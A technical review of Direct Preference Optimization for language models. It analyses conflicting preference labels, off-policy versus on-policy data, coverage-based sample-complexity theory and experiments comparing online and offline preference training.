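The paper presents the theorem as valid whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds. But the independence assumption already implies that model. Given a pair containing y₁ and y₂, the probability that y₁ is the winner is

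$$\frac{\pi_w(y_1)\,\pi_l(y_2)}{\pi_w(y_1)\,\pi_l(y_2)+\pi_w(y_2)\,\pi_l(y_1)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(y_1)}{\pi_l(y_1)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(y_2)}{\pi_l(y_2)}\right)$$

which is Bradley-Terry with log(π_w/π_l) as the reward.

Ordinary preference labels violate the independence assumption. Suppose every pair compares A with B, and B wins 73% of the time. The correct reward gap is 1, and DPO learns it. The formula gives a gap of 2, because B makes up 73% of the winners and 27% of the losers, and A the reverse. The formula is wrong here because it treats the winner and loser as independent, but the loser is always A when the winner is B.

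The theorem does apply if a strong model independently writes every winner and a weak model writes every loser. Suppose the strong model answers with a bulleted list 60% of the time and the weak one 20% of the time. The ratio π_w/π_l is then 3 for lists and 0.5 for plain text. At β = 1, DPO multiplies the odds of a list by 6. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, so the policy would write almost only lists, even if readers do not care about them and 40% of the winners are plain text. Replacing the weak model with one that also writes lists 60% of the time would remove the effect.

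### Batches with different labelling standards

Merging datasets with different labelling instructions can create the same problem as Anthropic's mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Suppose two batches compare the same responses A and B. In the first batch, annotators prefer A 80% of the time, perhaps because their instructions reward detail. In the second, where the instructions reward brevity, they prefer A only 40% of the time. DPO fits the pooled preference, and the reward gap is its log-odds:

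| Share of first batch | Share of second batch | Pooled preference for A | Fitted reward gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 10% | 76% | 1.15 |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 40% | −0.41 |

If the first batch makes up less than a quarter of the data, DPO ranks B above A. A small β magnifies the differences. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, the equal mix leaves B with 1.7% of the probability, and the 90/10 mix leaves it with 0.001%.

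The training loss does not reveal the conflict, because a gap of 0.41 correctly predicts the pooled 60%. With only two responses, there is also no triangle of comparisons to check for consistency. The target is wrong because 60% describes neither set of instructions and depends on how many labels each team produced.

Preference rates can differ between batches even if the annotators have identical tastes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that developers commonly combine several annotators' labels by majority vote. If each annotator independently prefers A 80% of the time, a majority of three prefers A about 90% of the time. Moving from single labels to majority votes would raise the fitted gap from 1.39 to 2.15.

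If the dataset records which batch each label came from, comparing preference rates between batches makes it easy to detect that they were labeled under different standards. One can then relabel a sample under a single standard, or include the labeling instructions in the prompt so that the policy learns both. Detection is much harder without those records. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses.

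### How serious is this for large models?

The one-parameter example is weak evidence of how large the problem is in a language model. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion trainable parameters, while a version of UltraFeedback with 61,100 pairs contains at most 122,200 responses. With enough training, a model that large can probably fit almost any labels on so few responses. Gopalan and colleagues' theory also relies on a large β, whereas *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports that practitioners often use values between 0.03 and 0.1.

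Their experiments with fewer trainable parameters suggest the same thing. Accuracy generally rose as they trained more of the network, but training more than 75% of it helped little. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was particularly clear when they trained only the last block of the network, or only small matrices added within it (LoRA). This is consistent with limited capacity doing the most harm when few parameters are trained.

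On the other hand, AuxDPO's 12-point lead on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback came from full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model. A model with enough parameters to fit the training pairs may also not fit them in a short training run, or may not express the right reward for new prompts. Wills and colleagues cite experiments by other researchers in which DPO and similar methods often improved preference accuracy only modestly. They suggest that this is partly due to the reference model's influence, so the modest gains aren't clear evidence of limited capacity.

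Limited capacity is therefore a plausible but unproven concern for full fine-tuning of large models, and a stronger one for methods like LoRA. Conflicting labels are more worrying for merged datasets, because a larger model does not make the labels consistent and may only fit the pooled 60% more precisely. A larger model can help if the prompts indicate which standard applies, for example when one batch contains only coding questions and the other only requests for advice. The model can then learn a different standard for each kind of prompt, and the proportions of the two batches matter less.

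## Why does off-policy data make DPO need more comparisons?

Even when unlimited, diverse data would lead DPO to the optimal policy, real datasets are limited, so the source of the responses affects how much each label improves the model. Off-policy data can waste labels because few of the pairs may involve the responses that matter most, and because DPO can fit a pair of very unlikely responses with little effect on what the model writes.

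### Few pairs concern the responses that matter

In the example with responses A, B and C, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. The reference policy produces C 5% of the time and the optimal policy produces it 21% of the time. If both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the reference policy, there is a 9.5% chance (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) that the pair compares C with another response. For pairs drawn the same way from the optimal policy, the chance is 33%.

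Estimating how much better C is than A, with a standard error of 0.1, therefore takes about 8,400 pairs from the reference policy and 2,600 from the optimal policy. Some of these pairs contain the same response twice, so only about 3,700 and 1,700 of them, respectively, need labels.

Errors about C are costly because the optimal policy produces C often. For any policy π, the shortfall in the objective J is exactly β times a KL divergence, and for small errors in the implicit reward r̂ it is approximately a variance:

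$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\hat r(y)-r(y)\big]$$

The variance is taken over responses from the optimal policy, so a small error matters more for a response that policy gives often. To reduce the average shortfall to 0.01, DPO needs about 820 pairs from the reference policy or 305 from the optimal policy.

The difference grows as the good response becomes rarer. If the reference policy produced C only 0.1% of the time, 10,000 pairs would contain about 20 comparisons between C and a different response. On-policy DPO can't sample from the optimal policy before training has found it, but it samples from policies that should get closer to it. As training raises the probability of C, C appears in more of the new pairs.

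### DPO can fit a pair without changing the model's answers much

The DPO loss depends on how much each response's probability has changed relative to the reference policy, not on how likely the response was to begin with. Suppose another model wrote the winning response in a style very different from that of the model being trained, so the response has a log-probability of −150, while the trained model's own answers to the same prompt have log-probabilities near −60. The table shows what happens as training raises the winner's probability, assuming β = 0.1 and the loser's probability stays the same.

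| Winner's log-probability | Margin | Gradient weight | How much less likely than the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −150, at the start | 0 | 0.50 | e⁹⁰ times |
| −127 | 2.3 | 0.09 | e⁶⁷ times |
| −60 | 9 | 0.0001 | equally likely |

By the second row, the pair has lost most of its influence on training, although the model would still practically never write the winner. For a 200-token response, reaching that point only requires making each token about 12% more likely on average. The model might do this by learning the other model's favourite phrases or formatting, without learning what made the answer better.

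If both answers in a pair come from the model itself and start at a log-probability of −60, moving the winner to −58 and the loser to −62 gives a margin of only 0.4 and leaves the gradient weight at 0.40. But the winner is now 55 times as likely as the loser, and the model might well give either one.

Some off-policy pairs compare two responses that neither the model being trained nor the optimal policy is likely to give. DPO's target for such a pair is still correct: if people prefer the winner 91% of the time, the reward margin should be 2.3. The label can still help if the model generalises from it to its own answers, but this is less direct than comparing those answers. Fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses first, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend, reduces the problem by making the winners more likely from the start.

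### Does the gradient vanish for off-policy winners?

*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that DPO cannot learn from such pairs at all, to motivate a method for reducing hallucinations in models that answer questions about images. The paper argues that as a winner's probability under the reference policy approaches zero, its implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), goes to infinity because the denominator goes to zero. The gradient weight would then fall to zero, and the most informative off-policy pairs would have no effect on training.

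A tiny π_ref does not by itself make the ratio π_θ/π_ref huge, because training starts with π_θ equal to π_ref. At that point the ratio is 1, the implicit reward is 0 and the gradient weight is 0.50, whether the response's log-probability is −60, −150 or −1,500. The ratio can become huge only if the trained policy gives the response a much higher probability than π_ref does, and by then the policy has already learned a great deal from the pair.

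The rest of the gradient does not vanish at the start either. If each possible next token has its own logit, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit is one minus the token's probability, so unlikely tokens get a larger push than likely ones. The weight falls later, as in the table above, because the ratio has grown and the pair already has a large margin.

Zhang and colleagues also say that DPO cannot learn responses that the reference policy would never generate. But an ordinary softmax model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the KL penalty for an unlikely response is finite. Always giving the response with a reference log-probability of −150 would lower J by 15 at β = 0.1, so the optimal policy would rarely give it unless its reward were exceptionally high. Their method may still benefit from having the model write its own pairs, since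 those are much closer to the answers it normally gives.

### A small test with more and more pairs

If off-policy pairs have little effect on the model's own answers, adding more of them might not help much. *Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)*, a blog post about DPO's limitations, reports a test on programming problems from the LeetCode website. GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and other models wrote the solutions, and LeetCode's tests determined which were correct. This gave 30,000 training pairs. The supervised model scored 21.2% before preference training.

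| Share of the pairs used | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.4% | 22.6% |
| 40% | 22.8% | 23.2% |
| 60% | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| 80% | 21.5% | 25.1% |
| 100% | 19.8% | 25.8% |

DPO did worst with the full dataset, while PPO kept improving. But there were only 474 test problems, so if each score is the share of problems solved, its standard error is about 2 percentage points, and the changes in DPO's scores could be due to chance. Besides getting its responses from a different source, PPO also differs from DPO in using a separate reward model and scoring individual tokens.

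*Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)* goes further and argues that the number of samples needed for accurate reward estimates grows exponentially with response length. That would be true if DPO had to learn about every possible response separately, but a language model shares parameters between responses, so it may need far fewer samples.

### How many more comparisons does the theory predict?

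*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, by Kim, Yun, Lee and Jun (January 2026), compares the number of labels that offline and on-policy DPO need. Its main results rest on four assumptions:

1. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
2. The optimal policy belongs to a simple class of policies, which reweight the reference policy by a linear function of each response's features. Its parameters θ\* are within a distance R of the reference policy's.
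3. The optimal policy's responses vary in every direction of the feature space.
4. Coverage changes fairly smoothly with the distance between a policy and the optimal one.

In the paper, a sampling policy covers the optimal policy with constant C if every linear function of the features varies at most C times as much over the optimal policy's responses as over the sampled ones. In the ABC example with a separate feature for each response, this constant is about 3.6 for the reference policy. The theorems use the largest such constant over all policies within distance R of the optimal policy, and C refers to that largest value from here on.

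Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for offline learning. Any method that learns only from labelled pairs sampled from the reference policy, including DPO, needs at least about C/ε² pairs in the worst case to get within a distance ε of θ\*, ignoring constants and the number of features.

The proof uses a reference policy that strongly favours one response, although the optimal policy gives all responses roughly equal probability. Suppose there are ten responses, and the reference policy gives one of them 99.2% of the probability and each of the others 0.09%. About 98% of the pairs then compare the common response with itself. In 10,000 pairs, each of the nine rare responses is compared with a different response only about 18 times.

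The on-policy algorithm is on-policy DPO with a fixed reference policy, and each round minimises the loss on the newest batch alone.

Kim and colleagues explain the advantage through what they call the coverage improvement principle. If the policy is at a distance r_k from the optimum before a round with n pairs, then with high probability its distance afterwards satisfies

$$r_{k+1}^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

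where C(r) is the worst coverage constant for any policy within distance r, and the symbol ≲ hides constants and logarithms. A policy closer to the optimum has better coverage. The next batch is therefore more informative, and the policy gets closer still.

The paper also proves that C(r) is at most e^{2r}. Suppose C(r) is that large, the hidden constants equal 1, the initial distance is 3 and each round uses 500 pairs:

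| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 6.0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.2 | 0.05 |

Under the same simplified formula, an offline learner would need about 161,000 pairs to reach a distance of 0.05, because its coverage constant stays at 403. The on-policy learner reaches that distance with 1,500 pairs. But further rounds of 500 pairs would hardly help it, since its distance levels off at about 0.047. Coverage is almost perfect by then, and only a larger batch would reduce the remaining noise.

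With large enough batches, the distance shrinks by a constant factor each round, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Up to constant factors, DPO needs C/ε² comparisons offline and C ln(1/ε) on-policy to reach an error of ε. At ε = 0.1, that is 100C comparisons offline and 2.3C on-policy.

The on-policy bound also has a term, R²/ε², for the noise that remains when coverage is good. Up to logarithms, the bound is the larger of R²/ε² and C ln(R/ε). If C = 10,000 and R = 5, reaching ε = 0.1 takes about a million comparisons with offline DPO and about 39,000 with on-policy DPO. Reaching ε = 0.01 takes 100 million and 250,000, and the on-policy number now comes from the R²/ε² term. On-policy DPO still needs four times as many comparisons to halve a very small error, but poor coverage no longer multiplies the number needed.

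These numbers describe how the required number of comparisons grows and are not suitable for planning a labelling budget. The published on-policy guarantee contains a constant of about 2,800, even when rewards are bounded as the comparison assumes, and it also grows with the number of features. At ε = 0.1, 100C is only 43 times 2.3C, which is too small a difference to offset that constant. The two theorems therefore cannot prove that on-policy DPO needs fewer labels at that accuracy, only that it eventually needs fewer as ε shrinks if coverage is poor enough.

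Varying the batch size can save even more labels. If coverage worsens quickly enough with distance, the first batch has to be large because coverage is still bad, and the last has to be large to reduce noise, but the batches in between can be much smaller.

### What does an error of ε mean?

The rates depend on how we measure error. In the theorems above, ε is a distance between parameters. The KL divergence is at most about the square of that distance, so a parameter error of 0.1 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.01 or less. Since the shortfall in J is proportional to the KL divergence, halving the shortfall takes about twice as many labels, while halving the parameter error takes four times as many.

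Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, use the shortfall in J as ε. They analyse a two-stage method that first samples from the reference policy and then from a policy it has learned. If D measures how badly the reference policy covers the space of possible rewards, their bound on the number of samples is

$$O\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{D^2}{\beta^2},\;\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\right)\log N\right)$$

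where N describes the size of the class of reward functions. With D² = 10 and β = 0.1, the two terms are 1,000 and 10/ε, so coverage stops affecting the bound once ε is below 0.01. This agrees with the paper by Kim and colleagues that online sampling pays for poor coverage once, instead of paying for it again with every increase in accuracy.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that learning from a fixed dataset can also achieve the 1/ε rate, provided the dataset covers the relevant pairs of policies. In these results, offline and online learning therefore differ mainly in how their bounds depend on coverage, and a fixed dataset with good coverage may need only slightly more comparisons than online learning.

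### Other sources of data have their own coverage

The lower bound of C/ε² is a worst case for pairs sampled from the reference policy. Those pairs are on-policy at the first update, so the theorem is about training without collecting new data as the policy changes. Kim and colleagues note that if other models generated the data, C must be replaced by those models' coverage constant, which can be larger or smaller.

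In the ABC example, the coverage constant with respect to the optimal policy is about 1.2 for a mixture that produces each response a third of the time, and 3.6 for the reference policy. In the mixture, 44% of pairs compare C with another response. DPO needs about 295 pairs from the mixture to reduce the average shortfall in J to 0.01, slightly fewer than the 305 it needs from the optimal policy. Although the mixture is off-policy, it is more data-efficient because it produces useful comparisons more often.

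A different mixture could be much worse. If other models produced C only 1% of the time, fewer pairs would include C than if the reference policy had written the responses.

Coverage constants from different papers are also hard to compare because they are defined differently. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) averages the probability ratio between two policies over responses from the policy to be covered, and states that this coverage governs how large a dataset must be to find the optimal policy. For the reference and optimal policies in the ABC example, the average ratio is 1.7, the largest ratio is 4.2, and the feature-based constant is 3.6.

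### Choosing pairs in advance

Kim and colleagues use deliberately chosen data in a sampler that needs only two rounds. In each round, half the pairs come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses that can be computed before training. The distribution is based on G-optimal design, a statistical method for choosing experiments to minimize the largest uncertainty about any prediction.

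The first round combines pairs from the reference policy with designed pairs. The designed pairs keep the first estimate from being badly wrong about any response, which ensures that the resulting policy covers the optimal one well. In the second round, pairs from that policy make the estimate accurate on the responses that matter most. The number of labels required is about

$$n\approx\frac{dR^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

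where d is the number of features and ε is now an error weighted by how the features vary under the optimal policy. C does not appear in the formula, and the result does not need the third assumption.

If d = 20, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, this gives 50,000 labels, ignoring constants. The offline bound for C = 10,000 is a million labels, though it uses a different measure of error. So well-chosen data can replace most of the repeated sampling in on-policy DPO, even though the designed responses may differ greatly from what the current policy would write.

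The sampler still needs one round of pairs from an updated policy, so it is not fully offline. It is also hard to use with a language model, because someone would have to know the relevant features, solve a design problem for every prompt, and obtain responses with the required features. The paper's experiments compare on-policy and off-policy training but do not include this sampler.

### Do some samplers make DPO converge in fewer steps?

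The choice of pairs can also affect how many optimisation steps DPO needs. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study this in a setting where each response has its own logit, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and gradients are exact. They measure error as the largest difference, over all pairs of responses, between the true reward gap and the implicit reward gap.

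If every response is equally likely to appear in a pair, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. This is linear convergence, meaning the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. In a constructed example with three responses, sampling responses uniformly cannot do better than linear convergence.

Their alternative mixes uniformly sampled pairs with pairs that usually set a high-reward response against a low-reward one. This helps because DPO's gradient depends on errors in predicted preferences, but the goal is to get the reward gap right. When one response is much better than the other, the logistic curve is flatter, so the same error in the reward gap produces a smaller error in the predicted preference. Under uniform sampling, DPO therefore corrects its errors on such pairs too slowly.

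To compensate, the sampler should choose a pair with reward gap z in proportion to the inverse of the curve's slope:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)}=e^z+e^{-z}+2$$

The constant 2 comes from the uniform pairs, and the exponentials come from the high-against-low pairs. A pair with a gap of 1 then appears 27% more often than one with no gap. With a suitable learning rate, each step cancels the main part of the error and leaves a remainder proportional to the square of the error.

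| Sampler | Bound on the error after T steps | Steps to guarantee an error below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.588^T | 9 |
| Mixed, using the true rewards | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 3 |
| Mixed, using the policy's implicit rewards | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 4 |

These rates are quadratic, meaning the error is roughly squared at each step. The version with true rewards is impractical because learning those rewards is the purpose of training, but the version with implicit rewards uses only the current and reference policies.

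The table does not show that mixed sampling needs fewer labels, because each exact-gradient step averages over every pair and its true preference probability, which effectively uses unlimited labels. With noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove that the mixed samplers can quickly reach an error of about 14 times the noise level if the noise is small. They leave open whether uniform sampling is worse in that setting.

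The quadratic rate comes from contrasting two samplers, so the rates do not favour on-policy sampling as such. Shi and colleagues classify both standard DPO with pairs from the reference policy and on-policy DPO as versions of the uniform sampler, applied to different distributions. They argue separately for sampling near the current policy, because errors affect J most for pairs that combine a likely response from the optimal policy with one from the current policy.

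For language models, they sample some pairs entirely from the current policy. In the others, one response comes from a policy that exaggerates what training has changed since the reference policy, and the other from a policy halfway between the two. The experiments used three rounds of training on two sets of prompts, with a reward model labelling the pairs. The table gives win rates against the reference model on test prompts:

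| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| The mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement over standard DPO came from sampling the current policy. The mixed sampler added 2.4 percentage points on Safe-RLHF but only 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt, where the standard deviation between runs was 0.9 points for sampling from the current policy and 1.7 for the mixed sampler. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the experiment measures how well each method learned that model's preferences, not whether people would prefer the responses.

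### Limits that also apply to online learning

On-policy DPO can only learn about a response after sampling it. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove that this can take a very long time, even with just two possible responses. If the reference policy gives the better response a tiny probability, the current policy may never produce it. The training data then contains no comparisons showing that this response is better, so DPO gets no signal to make it more likely.

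Xie and colleagues show that, for β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy from which on-policy DPO can run for up to ½e^{1/(8β)} rounds with every policy it produces at least 1/8 short of the optimum. The probability of this failure does not shrink as β does. Each round uses one pair. The limit is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01, but only about 32 at β = 0.03 and six at β = 0.05, so the bound is not very informative for the values of β that practitioners often use. They stress that this failure is distinct from the disadvantage of off-policy data, because it occurs despite on-policy sampling. Offline DPO fails on the same example.

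XPO, a proposed remedy, adds a term to the DPO loss that penalizes the policy for giving high probability to responses sampled from the reference policy, which pushes it to try other responses. XPO's guarantee does not require the reference policy to cover the optimal one, and in a preliminary experiment XPO matched other versions of DPO with considerably less preference data.

Better sampling can avoid the extra data that poor coverage requires, but learning still takes some data because the feedback is noisy. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound for any algorithm, online or offline, that learns from numerical ratings. To reduce the shortfall in J to a small ε, such an algorithm needs at least on the order of log N/(βε) ratings in the worst case.

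Saving labels may also require generating many more responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the two costs. Let C_cov be the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimal policy and under the reference policy. In the worst case, on-policy DPO needs a number of labels at least proportional to

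$$\min\!\big(C_{\mathrm{cov}},\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big)$$

where R_max is the highest possible reward. XPO avoids this dependence in the number of labels. But Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that accesses the language model by sampling from it must generate at least about that many responses, however few of them it labels. With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit can reach about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05.

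The SpannerSampling algorithm uses the reference policy to generate many candidate responses and requests feedback on a small, informative selection. It needs few labels, and the number of responses it generates grows only polynomially with C_cov. This is useful when labels are expensive and generation takes little compute, but if the reference policy almost never produces a good response, generating enough candidates can take too much compute.

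## Do experiments favour responses from the model being trained?

Most experiments favour responses from the model being trained, though the advantage ranges from large to barely measurable. In theory, on-policy DPO should eventually need fewer labels than training on a fixed dataset with poor coverage. Testing this requires changing which model generates the responses while keeping everything else the same. That is difficult because another model's responses usually differ in quality too, and new responses need new labels.

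The studies also use different baselines. Some compare the trained model's responses with another model's, while others compare its latest responses with ones it wrote before training began.

### Online feedback against a fixed dataset

Several later experiments build on the 2024 method of Guo and colleagues, in which a language model labels new pairs of responses from the current policy at every training step. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* explains that each labelled pair can then be used in the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss.

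Guo and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim and colleagues cite the paper by Guo and colleagues among those in which on-policy methods clearly beat offline methods that learn from human feedback. They also cite it for showing that DPO on fixed data stops improving early and can then get worse, which they later saw themselves.

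That comparison changes three things at once: the responses come from the current model, a language model rather than people labels them, and labelling continues throughout training. The result supports the procedure as a whole, but we can't tell how much the on-policy responses contributed.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) set up a more controlled comparison. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human judges and used it to relabel four public datasets: TL;DR, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's data, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on chatbot answers.

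The offline method trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method first used the same pairs to train a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, which then labelled fresh responses from the policy throughout training. Both methods learned from the same labels by the large judge, and both used the IPO loss rather than the DPO loss.

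Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, because both kinds eventually get worse as they move further from it. At the same divergence, the online policies generally won more often against a fixed opponent, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the online policies' advantage, since Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline method but only one configuration for the online method.

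This comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the responses, because the online policy also trained on more distinct pairs and used a different labeller. But that labeller, a smaller preference model, copied the judge imperfectly, so the online method performed better despite less accurate labels.

### Does coverage or quality explain the gap?

An online run produces responses from many versions of the policy, so its advantage might come just from covering more responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, about 128,000 (4,000 steps with 32 pairs each). Training a new policy on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because every update is the same. Tang and colleagues then trained on the same pairs in random order.

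After shuffling, the pairs were little better than the original offline data on three of the datasets, but came much closer to the online result on Chatbot Arena. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses can be slightly out of date.

This experiment controls for more than any other here. The prompts, responses, labels and number of pairs are identical. Only the order differs, and it determines how closely each pair matches the policy that trains on it. The gap therefore cannot be explained by the coverage of the dataset as a whole.

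This result may not carry over to DPO, because IPO's optimal policy depends on the data mixture even with unlimited data. At the end of an online run, the mixture consists of recent responses, whereas a shuffled run uses responses from every stage throughout. The two runs may therefore have different optimal policies, which would not happen with DPO if the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model. Tang and colleagues expect similar results for DPO but did not run this test with it.

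The effect of coverage also varied with the loss and model size. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only trains the model to imitate the winner of each pair, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. When they kept IPO but used larger policies, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed considerably on two of the three tasks they tested.

Another possible explanation is that the original responses were simply not good enough. Tang and colleagues therefore built new offline datasets from the policies that online training had produced. The large judge labelled all of them, and the prompts stayed the same:

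| Who wrote the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| The original sources | Hard to beat |
| The starting policy and the online policy after 800 steps | Similar, better or worse depending on the dataset |
| The online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Worse than when one response came from the starting policy |
| The online policy after 4,000 steps, both times | Only slightly better than no preference training |

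The rows differ in response quality as well as in which model wrote the responses, but this strengthens the conclusion, because the pairs in the last row contain the best responses and still helped little. Similarity between two responses from the same strong policy does not seem to explain this result, since the two responses in each third-row pair differ more and those pairs did no better.

Having at least one response that the starting policy would plausibly write seemed to help. The original pairs met this condition because Tang and colleagues had first fine-tuned the starting policy on all the responses in them. The offline data were therefore close to on-policy at the start, and the online advantage arose as the policy moved away from them, not from replacing unfamiliar responses with familiar ones.

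### Better at judging pairs, worse at writing

The offline policies were better than the online ones at the task they had trained on, which was classifying which of two responses is better. Their implicit rewards matched the judge's choice on 60% to 70% of the pairs in the preference dataset, compared with slightly under 50% for the online policies, which is no better than guessing. However, the online policies wrote better responses.

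Among the offline runs, accuracy was also only weakly related to response quality. This is possible because a policy can learn to classify pairs of responses that it would almost never write. Tang and colleagues found that in all their experiments the policy became less likely to write the winning responses in the dataset, and that the drop was largest in offline training.

Once an online policy learns to prefer the better of two responses, it produces different ones, and the next pairs come from those, so it never has a fixed set of pairs to learn. Tang and colleagues also tested whether the policies could classify pairs of their own responses, and even the online policies did no better than chance. An optimal policy would rank its own responses correctly, so none of these policies was close to optimal.

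Accuracy on stored pairs is therefore a poor way to choose between on-policy and off-policy data. The choice requires comparing responses sampled from the trained policies.

### When good responses are unlikely at the start

Tajwar and colleagues found that the value of on-policy sampling depends on how likely the reference policy is to write high-reward responses. They showed this with three artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on the length of the response:

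| Task | Which responses get a high reward | Responses in the preference data | On-policy DPO compared with offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | Very short ones, which the reference policy rarely writes | Similar to the reference policy's | Faster and better |
| Skew Length | Very short ones, which the reference policy rarely writes | 95% cut to much shorter lengths | Faster and better |
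| Mode Length | Ones of about average length | Similar to the reference policy's | About the same |

The first and last rows fit the theory of coverage. The Skew Length result is harder to explain by coverage alone, because on-policy DPO still did better even though the offline dataset includes many of the short responses that the policy needs to learn.

For on-policy DPO, Tajwar and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model trained on the same preference data that offline DPO used. As in Tang and colleagues' main comparison, both methods relied on the same original labels, but the on-policy runs had more training pairs and a different labeller.

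Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of the responses' age, although it uses PPO. The policy generated between 64 and 256 responses at a time and then trained on them in groups of 64. With 256, the policy had been updated three times since generating the responses by the time it trained on the last group. The same reward model scored all the responses. Fresher responses led to faster learning on Min Length and Skew Length but made little difference on Mode Length.

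Fresher responses had the same advantage on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions with simulated human preferences. Those runs trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with two other reinforcement-learning methods, so they support on-policy sampling in general but are only indirect evidence about DPO.

### Four combinations of winners and losers

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested in *3D-PROPERTIES* whether it matters which response in a pair is off-policy. They trained two sizes of Baichuan2, a Chinese and English language model, on competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset.

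To create the on-policy pairs, Yan and colleagues had the model write eight solutions to each problem before training. GPT-4 then chose the best and the worst, using the official solution as a guide. After removing problems whose eight solutions were all similarly good or bad, the researchers had 5,826 pairs. The off-policy pairs used the official solutions as winners and responses from Qwen1.5-7B, a fairly weak model, as losers.

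GPT-4 then graded the trained models' solutions from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage with full marks, averaged over MATH and a second mathematics test, SuperCLUE-Math:

| Winner | Loser | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Official solution | Model's own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
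| Model's own | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Official solution | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8% | 46.6% |

For the smaller model, fully on-policy pairs raised the score by about 5 points, while fully off-policy pairs lowered it by about as much. For the larger model, fully off-policy pairs still raised the score by 2 points and came within a point of the on-policy result. The test used 2,000 MATH problems, which gives a single score a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the larger model's difference between on-policy and off-policy pairs may be due to chance.

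The design changes more than who wrote the responses. GPT-4 compared the solutions in the on-policy pairs, but an official solution automatically counted as the winner. The official solutions were also presumably correct more often than the model's own attempts.

The on-policy pairs are also the only ones whose winner and loser come from the same source. In every other row, a model can distinguish the winner from the loser by style. For example, if official solutions are terse and Qwen's are chatty, DPO can fit many of the pairs by making the model terser without improving its mathematics. A fairer off-policy baseline would have another model write several solutions to each problem and GPT-4 choose the best and worst.

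Yan and colleagues propose a different explanation. They calculate that the gradient with respect to the loser's probability is π_θ(y_w)/π_θ(y_l) times as large as the gradient with respect to the winner's. They argue that as the loser becomes unlikely, DPO mostly suppresses it and loses control over the winner's probability. Off-policy losers start out unlikely, so they would reach this stage sooner.

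The imbalance appears only when we measure changes in probability. If we measure changes in log-probability instead, DPO's two gradients are equal and opposite for every pair, so the calculation alone cannot explain why off-policy pairs did worse. Yan and colleagues do have some direct evidence. They measured log-probabilities before and after training and found that those of the losing responses fell most slowly with fully on-policy pairs.

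### On-policy DPO over several rounds

In experiments published in January 2026, Kim and colleagues compare DPO trained on repeatedly refreshed pairs with DPO trained on pairs from the starting model. All the responses come from versions of the same model, and the same reward model labels them.

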